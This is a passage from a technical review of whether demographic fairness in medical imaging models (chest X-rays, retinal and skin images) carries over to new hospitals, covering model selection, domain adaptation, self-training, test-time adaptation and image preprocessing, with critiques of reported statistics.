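The study also merged the five outside collections into one test set, except where noted. The collections have very different age mixes. In the one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 27.7% of images come from people aged 18 to 40 and 0.9% from people over 80. In PadChest, from Alicante in Spain, the shares are 9.2% and 22.6%. An age gap in the merged set may therefore be partly a gap between hospitals. That could weaken its correlation with the age gap in Boston even if fairness carried over to each hospital separately.

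### Choosing a model before seeing the new hospital

If the home gap is a poor guide, a developer needs another way to choose a model. Yang and colleagues first discarded models whose AUC in Boston fell more than 5% below that of the best ordinary model. They then compared eight selection rules, all using only Boston data. Each rule's score was the gap of its selected model at an outside hospital minus the smallest gap that any candidate achieved there, so a score of zero would mean the selected model was the fairest available.

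They averaged the scores over 42 settings, which the available labels and attributes account for as follows.

| Outside collection | Labels | Attributes | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, Stanford | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| NIH, Bethesda | 4 | 2 (age, sex) | 8 |
| PadChest, Alicante | 4 | 2 (age, sex) | 8 |
| VinDr-CXR, Hanoi | 4 | 2 (age, sex) | 8 |
| SIIM, Bethesda | 1 (pneumothorax) | 2 (age, sex) | 2 |

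Choosing the model whose features contained the least demographic information led to smaller gaps at the outside hospitals, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the fairest Boston models from each algorithm, DANN's had the smallest average gap at the outside hospitals.

One plausible reason is luck. There were 216 models for each combination of label and attribute, so the smallest measured gap is probably due in part to the particular patients in the test set, and that part won't carry over to another hospital. A measure of information in the features is less directly affected by this problem because it doesn't depend on a few missed diagnoses in a small group.

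The 42 settings provide less evidence than their number suggests. Only eight involve race, four for race alone and four for sex and race together, and all eight use patients from Stanford, so the finding is weak evidence about whether racial fairness carries over to hospitals in general. Some settings also have very few sick patients. Of the 6,354 images in VinDr-CXR, 0.7% show pneumothorax, which leaves about 44 to divide between men and women, or among age groups. The results are also not independent of one another, because the same images and models recur in many settings.

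The published p-values overstate the certainty of the results. The article reports p = 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴ for the least-information rule against the smallest-gap rule, and p = 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN against ordinary training. Both come from a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which tests whether the values in one set tend to be higher than those in another. With 42 values in each set, an exact test could not give a p-value below about 6 × 10⁻²⁵, even if the two sets did not overlap. The published values can be so much smaller only because the test compared 1,000 bootstrap averages for each rule, obtained by repeatedly resampling the data.

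These 1,000 averages come from resampling the same patients, so they add no new observations. Suppose two rules had average scores of 3.0 and 2.8 points, each with a standard error of 0.3. If the errors were independent, an ordinary one-sided test would give p = 0.32, which is no real evidence of a difference. A rank-sum test on 1,000 bootstrap averages for each rule would give a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰, and running more resamples would lower it further.

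Restrepo and colleagues avoid this in their retinal benchmark. They calculate the difference between two models in every resample and count how often it falls on either side of zero. For B resamples,

p = 2 × min[(1 + number of differences ≤ 0) / (B + 1), (1 + number of differences ≥ 0) / (B + 1)]

With 1,000 resamples, a p-value computed this way cannot fall below about 0.002. The chest X-ray ranking may still be right, but its p-values should not count as evidence for it. The ranking also uses only the size of the gap, so it does not show whether DANN's smaller gaps came from finding more disease in the worse-served group or less in the better-served one.

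### Reconciling this with the invariance proofs

Hiding some demographic information could make models fairer at other hospitals, even though Parikh and colleagues proved that hiding all of it does not guarantee equal error rates. Yang and colleagues compared models that had kept different amounts of this information, and their AUC requirement excluded any model that had lost too much diagnostic information. In the oedema experiment by Parikh and colleagues, DANN left most of the information about sex in place, so any benefit it brings probably doesn't depend on complete removal.

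A hypothetical model shows how both results can hold. Its scores average 0 for healthy patients and 2 for sick ones, each with a standard deviation of 1, and it refers everyone who scores above 1. At the clinic, 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones are sick. The model also detects patients' age and adds a fixed amount to every older patient's score.

| Added to older patients' scores | Sensitivity, older / younger | Referred, older / younger |
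|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% / 84% | 50% / 23% |
| 0.25 | 89% / 84% | 43% / 23% |
| 0 | 84% / 84% | 36% / 23% |
| −0.64 | 64% / 84% | 23% / 23% |

Halving the age bonus cuts the gap in sensitivity from 9 points to 5, and removing it closes the gap. Marginal alignment goes further because it requires equal referral rates. Since more of the older patients are sick, the model can equalise the rates only by marking their scores down, which creates a 20-point gap in the opposite direction. The oedema results of Parikh and colleagues followed a similar pattern.

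The bonus is also likely to be wrong at another hospital, because the model learns it from the prevalence and the images in Boston, and a different hospital may have a different age pattern. Weakening the bonus acts as regularization, which discourages the model from relying on patterns that fit the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Parikh and colleagues, who favour this explanation, recommend keeping the least demographic information that still allows accurate and fair prediction. This is similar to choosing the model with the least demographic information among those with adequate AUC.

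The result is also compatible with the proof in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, because that proof does not cover test data that differ from the training data.

Regularization remains a hypothesis here, because none of these studies varied the strength of a demographic shortcut and followed its effect from one real hospital to another. Using demographic information to select a model is also difficult in practice. Parikh and colleagues point out that the amount a probe can recover depends on the dataset as well as the model, so features that reveal little about patients in Boston may reveal more about patients in Hanoi.

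### Later tests with chest X-rays

The 2026 study *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* shows how much gaps vary between hospitals, though it does not compare fairness algorithms. It tested up to 117 chest X-ray models on five collections. In MIMIC-CXR, no model had a significant racial difference in AUC, but 107 of the 117 had a significant racial difference in false-positive rate. The median difference between the racial groups with the highest and lowest false-positive rates was 11.8 points, while chance alone would typically produce 3.8. In CheXpert, the difference was significant in 54 models, and the median was 5.9 points, compared with 2.9 expected by chance.

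For sex, the share of models with a significant difference in false-positive rate varied even more:

| Collection | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 93 of 117 |
| CheXpert | 55 of 117 |
| PadChest | 46 of 54 |
| VinDr-CXR | 36 of 90 |
| NIH | 0 of 54 |

A developer who tested only on the NIH images would have missed the problem, which appeared in most models when they were tested in Alicante. Comparisons with the Boston experiment need to account for the type of error, because these were false alarms, whereas Yang and colleagues mainly counted missed disease. They did find that models with larger gaps in one kind of error tended to have larger gaps in the other, though with exceptions.

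Two studies of particular fairness methods included data from outside hospitals. One of them, *FairREAD* (2024), removes demographic information from the features and then adds some of it back in a controlled way. Its models, trained on CheXpert, had better accuracy and smaller demographic gaps on MIMIC-CXR than every competing method for cardiomegaly and pleural effusion. This encouraging result suggests that a method can work at a new hospital without keeping demographic information to a minimum. But the study tested only one transfer between hospitals and two findings. The researchers left out pneumonia and fracture because some groups in the test set had too few cases.

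Li and colleagues tested their synthetic-image method on three outside collections of skin images, brain scans and chest X-rays. Its accuracy remained competitive with other methods, but its fairness results were no longer consistent. It did better than the other methods on some fairness measures and worse on others.

### The missing retinal experiment

In the Boston study, Yang and colleagues also trained models to detect retinopathy on ODIR, a collection of 6,800 fundus images. They found a 43-point gap in missed disease between patients aged 60 to 80 and those aged 18 to 40, and a 3-point gap between the sexes. Fairness methods could narrow the gaps with little loss of AUC, but the models were tested only on images from the same collection. The skin models, which had gaps below 2 points, were not tested on outside images either, so the finding that fairness fails to carry over comes from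 chest X-rays alone.

*Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective* (2025), a later retinal study, found that AUC for glaucoma fell further on a Spanish dataset than on two Chinese ones. The paper interprets this as a gap between ethnic groups, but cameras and diagnostic criteria may also have differed. It also compares countries, not patients at one clinic.

Restrepo and colleagues fine-tuned six large image-and-text models on the Brazilian collections and ran 192 tests on datasets other than the one used for training. Accuracy improved by an average of 1.2 points in these tests, compared with 3.3 points on new images from the training collection. They summarize the transfers by AUC, accuracy and calibration, but not by gaps between groups. Only three of the ten datasets have usable records of age and sex, which would have limited such an analysis.

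AUC would be a poor substitute for measuring those gaps. *OphMAE* (2026) compares a new retinal model with RETFound across several eye diseases. Each model's AUC and accuracy were nearly equal across sexes and racial groups, but sensitivity and the reliability of positive and negative results often differed substantially. The largest differences were between age groups, as in ODIR. Neither model was fairer for every disease, group and measure.

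*FairEnc*, the glaucoma model that moved from scanning laser images to colour photographs with a new final classifier, is the closest test of whether fairness itself carries over. Its fairness training used only the laser images, yet on the photographs it had the smallest gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds of all the models compared, for both sex and age. The age result is stronger evidence because the fairness training did not include age. However, some of the other models diagnosed glaucoma better, and weaker models tend to have smaller gaps, which may explain part of the advantage. The new classifier also needed labelled photographs from the target, which a clinic adopting a finished model may not have.

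## Does adapting a model to unlabelled images from a new clinic narrow the gap?

Adapting a model to unlabelled images from a new clinic often makes it more accurate there, but does not reliably narrow the gap between groups. In the main retinal experiment, adaptation raised AUC for Asian, Black and White patients by almost the same amount, so the gap stayed the same. Few other studies of medical images report results by group.

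The usual setting is unsupervised domain adaptation, which trains a model on labelled source images and unlabelled target images, as DANN does. Many newer methods also use the model's own predictions as labels for the target images.

### Training on the model's own labels

Self-training repeats a short cycle:

1. Train a model on the labelled source images.
2. Use it to predict a diagnosis for every target image.
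3. Keep the predictions with high confidence, for example a probability above 95%, and treat them as correct. These are called pseudo-labels.
4. Train the model on the source images and the pseudo-labelled target images together, then return to step 2.

Many versions also use consistency training, which alters each target image, for instance by cropping it or changing its contrast, and trains the model to give the altered image the same label. This teaches the model to ignore differences unrelated to the disease, which may include differences between cameras.

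The confidence threshold can favour one group. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 unlabelled images from each of two groups, and the model is confident about 800 images from group A but only 400 from group B. Two thirds of the pseudo-labels then come from group A. If the model is also wrong more often about group B, training reinforces those mistakes, because nobody checks the labels.

CDTrans, a method used in the retinal experiment, adds cross-domain attention. It pairs source images with similar target images and divides each into small patches. For each source patch, an attention layer finds the most similar target patches and blends their features. This encourages the model to represent source and target images in the same way. CDTrans still uses pseudo-labels to choose the pairs, so it can make the same kind of mistake.

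### The same patients, imaged in two ways

*FairDomain* (Tian, Wen and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of changing the image type from the effect of changing the population by using two types of image from the same patients at an eye hospital of Harvard Medical School. The source images were en face images, which are front views of the retina computed from OCT scans, and the target images were scanning laser ophthalmoscopy (SLO) images.

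The researchers assembled two datasets of 10,000 patients each, one for detecting glaucoma and one for outlining parts of the optic disc. They used 8,000 patients in each for training and 2,000 for testing. In the glaucoma dataset, 76.8% of patients were White, 14.5% Black and 8.7% Asian, and 4% were Hispanic. The diagnoses came from visual field tests, which measure what a patient can see, so they did not depend on how either type of image looked.

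The pairing also made the task easier because prevalence was the same in the source and the target, so matching their features did not force the model to make errors. A real clinic would probably differ from the source in prevalence as well as in its images.

### An attention module that needs the patient's group

Tian and colleagues tested existing adaptation methods and then added a component of their own, the fair identity attention module. It uses the patient's race, sex or ethnicity to decide which parts of the image to emphasize. If E_i represents the image patches, E_a the demographic label and E_p the positions of the patches, the module calculates

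Q = W_Q(E_a + E_p), K = W_K(E_i + E_p), V = W_V(E_i + E_p)

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √D) V

The W terms are parameters the model learns. The query Q comes from the demographic label, while the keys K and values V come from the image. Multiplying Q by K gives each patch a relevance score for that group. Dividing by √D keeps the scores from becoming too large, and the softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The module uses these weights to average the values, then adds the original image features to the result.

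For example, suppose an image has only two patches, one showing the rim of the optic disc and the other background. If one group's query gives the patches scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 88% and 12%. If another group's query gives both patches a score of 1, each gets 50%. The model would extract different features from the same image depending on the patient's recorded group.

The formula does not require equal performance across groups. It may help if glaucoma looks different in different groups, but it also lets the model raise or lower a patient's score because of race, much as the model in the earlier example did with age.

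The clinic must also supply a demographic label for every patient, including those the model diagnoses after training. Tian and colleagues' formal description of the target data lists only images, so a clinic with only images could not use the module. One possible solution is to predict the missing labels. *FairLLaVA* (2026) reports that a ready-made model predicted sex from chest X-rays at two new hospitals with scores of 0.95 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Other fairness methods don't need demographic labels during training. One of these, described in *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), cut the racial gap in false-positive rates from 15.7 to 10.7 percentage points on one set of glaucoma data, though it is not an adaptation method.

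### A higher AUC for everyone and the same gap

The table shows AUC for glaucoma by race. The gap is the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups.

| Model and test images | Asian | Black | White | Overall | Gap | Equity-scaled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, en face | 0.788 | 0.730 | 0.815 | 0.803 | 0.085 | 0.730 |
| Source model, SLO | 0.555 | 0.511 | 0.524 | 0.537 | 0.044 | 0.508 |
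| CGDM, SLO | 0.662 | 0.604 | 0.671 | 0.618 | 0.067 | 0.556 |
| CDTrans, SLO | 0.658 | 0.614 | 0.628 | 0.633 | 0.044 | 0.603 |
| CDTrans with the module, SLO | 0.663 | 0.619 | 0.631 | 0.636 | 0.044 | 0.606 |

Without adaptation, the racial gap halved on SLO images, but only because the model was barely better than guessing for every group. CDTrans raised AUC by 0.103 for Asian and Black patients and by 0.104 for White patients, leaving the gap at 0.044. The attention module added another 0.003 to 0.005 for each group and did not change the gap either.

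CGDM, which trains the model so that source and target images produce similar weight updates, widened the gap to 0.067. It raised AUC by 0.147 for White patients and 0.093 for Black patients. Every group still did better than with the unadapted model.

Adaptation also widened the ethnic gap. CDTrans raised AUC from 0.539 to 0.635 for non-Hispanic patients and from 0.501 to 0.579 for Hispanic patients, so the gap grew from 0.038 to 0.056. With the module, the gap was 0.049. The gap between the sexes never exceeded 0.012.

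The best adapted model had an AUC of 0.636, far below the source model's 0.803 on en face images. IRM, a source-only method trained without SLO images, did better than all the adaptation methods, with an overall AUC of 0.672 and a racial gap of 0.009.

The differences between groups are imprecise, and the results come without margins of error. If the test set has the same racial mix as the whole dataset, it includes about 290 Black and 174 Asian patients. Even if half of each group had glaucoma, which would help precision, a gap of 0.044 would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.15. There would be only about 80 Hispanic patients. The results therefore give no good evidence that adaptation narrowed the racial or ethnic gap, but they don't rule out a moderate change in either direction.

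### How the equity score can rise when the gap widens

Tian and colleagues judged the methods mainly by equity-scaled AUC:

equity-scaled AUC = overall AUC / (1 + Δ)

Δ is the sum of the distances between each group's AUC and the overall AUC. For the unadapted model on SLO images,

Δ = |0.537 − 0.555| + |0.537 − 0.511| + |0.537 − 0.524| = 0.057

so the score is 0.537 / 1.057 = 0.508. For CDTrans, Δ is 0.025 + 0.019 + 0.005 = 0.049, and the score is 0.633 / 1.049 = 0.603. Nearly all of this increase comes from the higher overall AUC. If Δ had stayed at 0.057, the score would still have risen to 0.599. The module left Δ at 0.049, so its further gain, from 0.603 to 0.606, comes entirely from overall AUC.

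CGDM nearly doubled Δ, from 0.057 to 0.111, but its equity-scaled AUC was still higher than the unadapted model's because its overall AUC rose from 0.537 to 0.618. A higher equity-scaled AUC can therefore mean a smaller gap, better average performance or both. *FairLLaVA* adds that uncertainty in either measure makes the score less reliable.

Tian and colleagues conclude that their module significantly improves performance and fairness. In the classification results, equity scores rose and every racial group had small gains, including 0.005 for Black patients, but the racial gap didn't shrink. Compared with CDTrans alone, the module raised AUC for Hispanic patients by 0.010 and slightly narrowed the ethnic gap, which was still larger than before adaptation.

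Group disparities reportedly worsened in general when the source model was applied to the target images. In glaucoma classification, however, the gaps in AUC shrank for race, ethnicity and sex, and the equity scores fell because overall AUC fell.

The glaucoma experiment reported AUC but no sensitivity or specificity, so its results cannot show whether adaptation brought the model closer to equal opportunity.

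### Outlining the cup and the rim

The other task was to outline the optic cup (the hollow in the centre of the disc) and the rim around it. Tian and colleagues measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

Adaptation raised accuracy for the cup and narrowed the racial gap. On SLO images, the unadapted model had an overall Dice score of 0.700 and a gap of 0.037 between the best-served and worst-served groups. DAFormer, an existing adaptation method, raised the score to 0.804 and cut the gap to 0.022. Adding the attention module raised the score to 0.810 and cut the gap to 0.017.

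The rim results depended much more on the method:

| Method | Asian | Black | White | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.499 | 0.495 | 0.027 |
| DAFormer | 0.334 | 0.345 | 0.329 | 0.332 | 0.016 |
| DAFormer with the module | 0.522 | 0.539 | 0.530 | 0.531 | 0.017 |
| CBST | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.719 | 0.702 | 0.069 |

DAFormer narrowed the gap but made the outlines worse for every group, which is levelling down. Adding the module raised DAFormer's score from 0.332 to 0.531. Tian and colleagues emphasize this improvement, but much of it only made up for the harm DAFormer had done. CBST, a self-training method, had the largest gap but produced the best outlines for every group. Its score for Black patients was 0.111 higher than that of DAFormer with the module. A clinic that chose by the gap alone would pick DAFormer, even though it was the worst of the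 four methods for all three groups.

### Mixed results in skin images

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also tested this question directly, using skin images, in *Achieving Reliable and Fair Skin Lesion Diagnosis via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They used six public datasets, treating each in turn as the unlabelled target. For three of the targets, they compared how well models told melanoma from ordinary moles across groups defined by skin colour or age. Their main fairness measure divides the worst-served group's performance by the best-served group's, so 100% means equal performance.

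Whether DANN narrowed the gap between skin colours depended on how many datasets the model was trained on. With one source dataset at a time, DANN raised AUC from 69.9% to 84.3% on average, but the fairness ratio, which is higher when performance is more equal, fell from 82.4% to 74.1%. With the other five datasets combined as the source, DANN raised AUC from 84.0% to 92.2%, and the ratio rose from 79.6% to 87.1%.

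For age, DANN raised the ratio in all four comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. Results were less consistent on a second measure, which compares how often the model recognizes each diagnosis in each group. On a target dataset of clinical photographs, DANN lowered this measure from 54.7% to 47.3% with single sources and raised it from 46.3% to 48.4% with combined sources. M³SDA, a method designed to adapt from several sources, reached 68.9%.

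Wang and colleagues conclude that adaptation can reduce bias against minority groups. Their results support this most strongly when the developer has several sources. They suggest that a wider range of patients in the combined data may explain the improvement, but leave the cause for later research. The mix of diagnoses may matter too. In tests with eight diagnoses and one source, the model's error correlated more strongly with the difference in diagnoses between source and target (0.78) than with the difference in the images' pixels (0.31).

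The skin-colour test was also small. The target dataset had only 439 images of melanomas and moles, a minority of them showing dark skin. The researchers shrank every image to 64 × 64 pixels. They also tested fairness on the target's training and test images together, so the model had probably adapted to some of the images it was tested on.

Results outside medical imaging also suggest that adaptation does not automatically produce equality between demographic groups. *Domain adaptive uplift modeling across heterogeneous mental health cohorts* compared DANN with an unadapted model for predicting how much patients would benefit from treatment. DANN did not consistently reduce the differences by gender or education, which were already small. The cohorts differed mainly in how patients' outcomes were recorded, and matching features does not correct for that.

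### Adapting without the source images

A hospital that sells or shares a model may be unable to share its patients' images. Source-free adaptation needs only the trained model and unlabelled images from the new clinic. Test-time adaptation updates the model during clinical use, as new images arrive.

The simplest version recalculates the averages that the network uses to standardize its features, so that they fit the new images. *Tent* (2020) also adjusts the scale and shift of the standardized features to make the predictions more certain. It does this by reducing their entropy:

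H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Here p_k is the predicted probability of diagnosis k. Entropy is highest when all diagnoses have the same probability and zero when one has a probability of 1. Reducing it tends to push a score of 0.6 towards 1 and a score of 0.4 towards 0. This helps if most scores are already on the correct side of 0.5. But if many sick patients in one group score 0.4, the adapted model may give them even lower scores and still miss them.

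*EviATTA* (2026), a paper on outlining structures in medical images, divides test-time methods into those that reduce entropy and those that require consistent predictions for altered versions of an image. According to the paper, errors can accumulate in both because the model trains on unreliable signals. *EviATTA*'s own method uses a small amount of guidance from an expert.

No published test of source-free or test-time adaptation on medical images appears to report results by demographic group. Experiments on everyday images give some reason for concern. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) compares eight methods with an unadapted model that had 92.1% accuracy on average and 70.9% in its worst group. Six of the eight lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 to 30 points, while average accuracy changed by less than two points. For example, Tent lowered average accuracy by 0.5 points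 and worst-group accuracy by 7.4, while MEMO raised the average slightly but lowered worst-group accuracy by 6.2 points. The remaining two methods raised worst-group accuracy to about 76%.

A clinic that monitored only the average would have missed most of this harm. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) similarly found that overall accuracy could hide the conditions in which adaptation failed or did almost nothing. It tested three methods on 75 combinations of image corruption and severity.

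### Balancing self-training between groups

An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, tested whether self-training could be made fairer. They trained models to classify the gender of faces in one public collection, adapted them to another, and measured the equalized odds gap between racial groups. The starting model had already been trained for fairness on the first collection.

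| Training | Accuracy on target | Equalized odds gap on target |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness training on the source only | 74.4% | 9.8 points |
| With DANN | 74.3% | 8.3 points |
| With ordinary self-training | 83.9% | 9.3 points |
| With balanced self-training | 85.5% | 5.7 points |

The gap was only 2.4 points on the source data, so most of it appeared when the model was moved to the target data. Ordinary self-training raised accuracy by 9.5 points but barely changed the gap, similar to the CDTrans result for glaucoma and race.

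The balanced version gives more weight to groups with few confident pseudo-labels. In the earlier example, with 800 confident images from group A and 400 from group B, group A would get a weight of one third and group B two thirds. The full method uses a separate weight for each combination of demographic group and predicted class, and recalculates the weights during training. When the researchers gave every combination the same fixed weight, the gap was 7.7 points instead of 5.7.

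This approach needs each target patient's demographic group, but not the diagnosis. It also needs image alterations that leave both unchanged, and An and colleagues excluded any that might change a person's apparent group. In retinal images, a large colour change could alter the apparent pigment, and a blur could erase microaneurysms. When the alterations were limited to cropping and flipping, accuracy on the target fell from 85.5% to 77.3%, although the gap stayed small at 4.3 points.

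Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness across domains*, propose a method that doesn't need demographic labels for the target images. It separates an image's content from its style and from signs of the person's group, then uses the style of the target images to create new training examples. They report a 6.5% gain in fairness over the strongest competing adaptation method. But their main measure is demographic parity, and none of their four datasets contains medical images.

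### What theory can guarantee without target diagnoses

An and colleagues also prove a limit on the gap after self-training. If a teacher model supplies the pseudo-labels and a student model learns from them, then under certain conditions

equalized odds gap ≤ [2 / (c − 1)] × (γ + μ + cR)

- γ is the largest difference in the teacher's error rate between any two groups, where a group is a combination of demographic group and true class.
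- μ is how often the student may disagree with the teacher.
- R is the share of images, in the worst group, for which altering the image can change the student's prediction.
- c measures how well the alterations connect similar images within a group, including images from the source and the target. It must be greater than 3.

With c = 5, γ = μ = 5% and R = 2%, the gap can be at most 10 points. Under the formula, balancing helps because R depends on the group with the least consistent predictions, and a biased teacher weakens the guarantee.

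The guarantee requires the teacher to be wrong on fewer than a third of the images in every group, averaged over source and target. The unadapted glaucoma model would almost certainly fail this condition for Black patients, for whom its AUC on SLO images was 0.511. The guarantee is therefore least likely to apply when the new images have reduced the model's accuracy most. Adaptation is harder still if an entire group is missing from the source data. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) develops a separate theory for this case.

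Pham, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Fairness and Accuracy under Domain Generalization*, derive a bound for a developer who has several labelled sources and no target images. They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups' average scores among the sick plus the same difference among the healthy. In words,

target unfairness ≤ average source unfairness + √2 × distance from the target images to the nearest source + √2 × largest distance between the features of any two sources

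Each distance is the sum of four component distances, one for each combination of demographic group and diagnosis. Each component ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

Training can reduce the source unfairness and the distance between the sources' features, but not the distance to the target images, because that depends on the images themselves. If the new images look completely different, as SLO images may to a model trained on en face images, that term is about 5.7. Unfairness cannot exceed 2, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

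Pham and colleagues also prove that fairness carries over perfectly if the target is a mixture of the sources and the features have the same distribution at every source within each combination of group and diagnosis. A new clinic might meet this condition if it used the same scanners as the earlier hospitals in different proportions, but would not if it used a new type of scanner. Pham and colleagues tested a method based on their theory using Boston chest X-rays, with age bands as the domains and sex as the demographic group. It balanced accuracy and fairness better than the alternatives. Tian and colleagues object that treating age bands as domains is unrealistic, because shifts in medical images typically come from different imaging technologies.

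Theory offers more when only prevalence changes, because each group's sensitivity and specificity then carry over from the source. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, show that a clinic can use them to estimate each group's new prevalence without any diagnoses:

prevalence = (share referred − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

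Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% for women at the source, and refers 24% of the women at the new clinic. The estimated prevalence is (24 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 20%. The clinic could then work out that about two thirds of the women it refers have the disease. It would need to know each patient's group but would not have to diagnose anyone.

The calculation fails if a new camera changes how the disease looks. The same 24% referral rate might then reflect more disease or more false alarms, and the clinic cannot tell which from unlabelled images alone. It then needs diagnoses for some of its own patients to measure sensitivity in each group.

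## What can be done before any image from the new population is available?

A developer with no images from the new population has to guess what will be different there and train the model to handle it. Such methods can raise accuracy at unfamiliar hospitals. A few chest X-ray experiments also found smaller gaps between demographic groups at hospitals left out of training, but that evidence is weak, and there is almost none for retinal images.

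Clinics often buy a finished model before they have shared any images with its developer. US regulators had approved 882 AI medical devices by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. In the same article, Haoran Zhang, a lead author of the Boston chest X-ray study by Yang and colleagues, recommends training models on your own data whenever you have enough, but a clinic that has just started screening doesn't have enough.

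Some developers vary the look of the training images so that the model cannot rely on one appearance. Others remove or weaken possible shortcuts, which are features that predict the diagnosis in the training data without being signs of disease. Developers can also give more training weight to the hospital or group for which the model performs worst. These source-only methods can outperform adaptation. In Tian and colleagues' glaucoma experiment, one of them beat every method that used the target images.

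### Distorting the training images

Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, distorted chest X-rays to make a patient's race, age or sex harder for a model to recognize. They rotated the images by up to 90 degrees in either direction, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and applied a fisheye distortion. They used the model to detect ten findings in 194,359 images of 44,953 Asian, Black and White patients from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection.

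Race did become harder to recognize. A network trained for that purpose had an AUC of about 0.95 on ordinary images and between 0.71 and 0.83 on distorted ones, depending on the group. Sex stayed almost as easy to recognize as before (0.992 and 0.986). The effect on the diagnostic model's gaps was mixed:

| Average gap over ten findings | Race | Age | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, ordinary training | 0.055 | 0.208 | 0.027 |
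| Error rate, distorted images | 0.052 | 0.179 | 0.021 |
| AUC, ordinary training | 0.040 | 0.114 | 0.010 |
| AUC, distorted images | 0.035 | 0.125 | 0.014 |

All the error-rate gaps narrowed, but the AUC gaps for age and sex widened. The changes are small compared with the uncertainty. For race, the 95% interval for the error-rate gap ran from 0.010 to 0.100 before and from 0.007 to 0.097 after. Average AUC for the findings fell from 0.744 to 0.724, so some of the narrowing may be levelling down. The figures don't show what would happen elsewhere, because the test patients came from the same Boston collection as the training patients.

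A clinic could also try this on a finished model, without retraining it, by averaging its scores over 12 distorted copies of each X-ray. This cut the racial gap in error rate to 0.047 and the age gap to 0.181. But it widened the racial gap in precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, from 0.044 to 0.060.

The same distortions would probably work less well on retinal images. They don't change the background colour, and shrinking a photograph to 40% could erase microaneurysms. Changing the colours seems a more natural choice, and it gave most of the improvement on tissue slides in Ktena and colleagues' study. But Coyner and colleagues' networks could predict race even from vessel maps that had no background colour.

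### Cropping and masking

In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) ran a more direct test, on images from a hospital the diagnostic model had not seen. They trained the model on 34,400 Boston X-rays, one per patient, and tested it on 51,627 from Stanford's CheXpert. They compared three ways of preparing the images. Masking blanks out everything beyond a margin around the lungs, cropping keeps a rectangle that contains the lungs, and contrast adjustment evens out the contrast within small tiles. They measured the racial information in each network's features by training probes on them.

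| Preparation | AUC for race, Stanford | AUC for findings, Stanford | Racial gap in AUC, Boston | Racial gap in AUC, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.033 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.032 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.035 | 0.068 |
| Contrast adjustment | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.028 | 0.071 |

Cropping narrowed the gap at Stanford by 0.010, to 0.068, with almost no loss of accuracy. This is encouraging for such a simple step, but the gaps are reported without margins of error, and the remaining gap was still about twice as large as in Boston. It is also unclear why cropping helped. Sutariya and Petersen recommend it because it reduces racial information, but masking removed more of that information without changing the gap. Contrast adjustment narrowed the gap nearly as much as cropping, even though it removed no racial information.

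### RED-Sphere: training on White patients only

*RED-Sphere*, a retinal method from July 2026, learns which parts of each image to weaken, whereas cropping removes the same region from every image. Its developers trained and tuned it only on scanning laser images of White patients in Harvard-FairVision, then tested it on Asian and Black patients. For macular degeneration, with four grades from normal to late, they trained on 4,873 images and tested on 706 Asian and 1,171 Black patients. For retinopathy, where the model had to decide whether the disease threatened sight, they trained on 4,702 images and tested on 764 Asian and 1,457 Black patients.

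The method is an addition to an ordinary image network, and it works as follows:

1. Software maps the edges in the image, meaning the places where brightness changes sharply, and also maps where the network's features are strongest.
2. A small network combines the two maps into a mask M, with values from 0 to 1. A high value marks a place where the model may be relying on a shortcut.
3. A gate weakens the features F at those places.
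4. A classifier compares the direction of the resulting features with a learned direction for each diagnosis, and picks the closest.

Edges are a risky thing to suppress, because haemorrhages and drusen have edges as well as blood vessels. The gate therefore always keeps part of the original signal:

gated features = F × (1 + ρ − αM)

The developers set ρ to 0.5 and started α at 0.2, and training can then change α. At the start, the gate multiplies features by 1.5 where the mask is 0 and by 1.3 where it is 1, so it weakens the most suspect features by only 13% relative to the least suspect.

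During training, an extra branch of the model makes predictions from the suspect features alone (F × M). One penalty pushes these predictions towards the main ones, and another keeps the two sets of features pointing in different directions. The developers discard this branch after training.

The final classifier uses the cosine of the angle between the patient's features z and the direction w for each diagnosis:

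score = (z · w) / (|z| |w|)

The diagnosis depends on the angle of the feature vector, so it would not change if a brighter image merely doubled every feature. Training also uses a wider margin for rare diagnoses to keep the common ones from dominating.

The developers added the method to ten types of network and trained each three times. Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each diagnosis, so a rare diagnosis counts as much as a common one. The table shows averages over the ten networks and the two test groups, on a scale from 0 to 100.

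| Disease | Macro-F1, ordinary | Macro-F1, RED-Sphere | AUC, ordinary | AUC, RED-Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 23.5 | 24.8 | 49.8 | 54.3 |
| Retinopathy | 47.8 | 50.8 | 55.5 | 59.5 |

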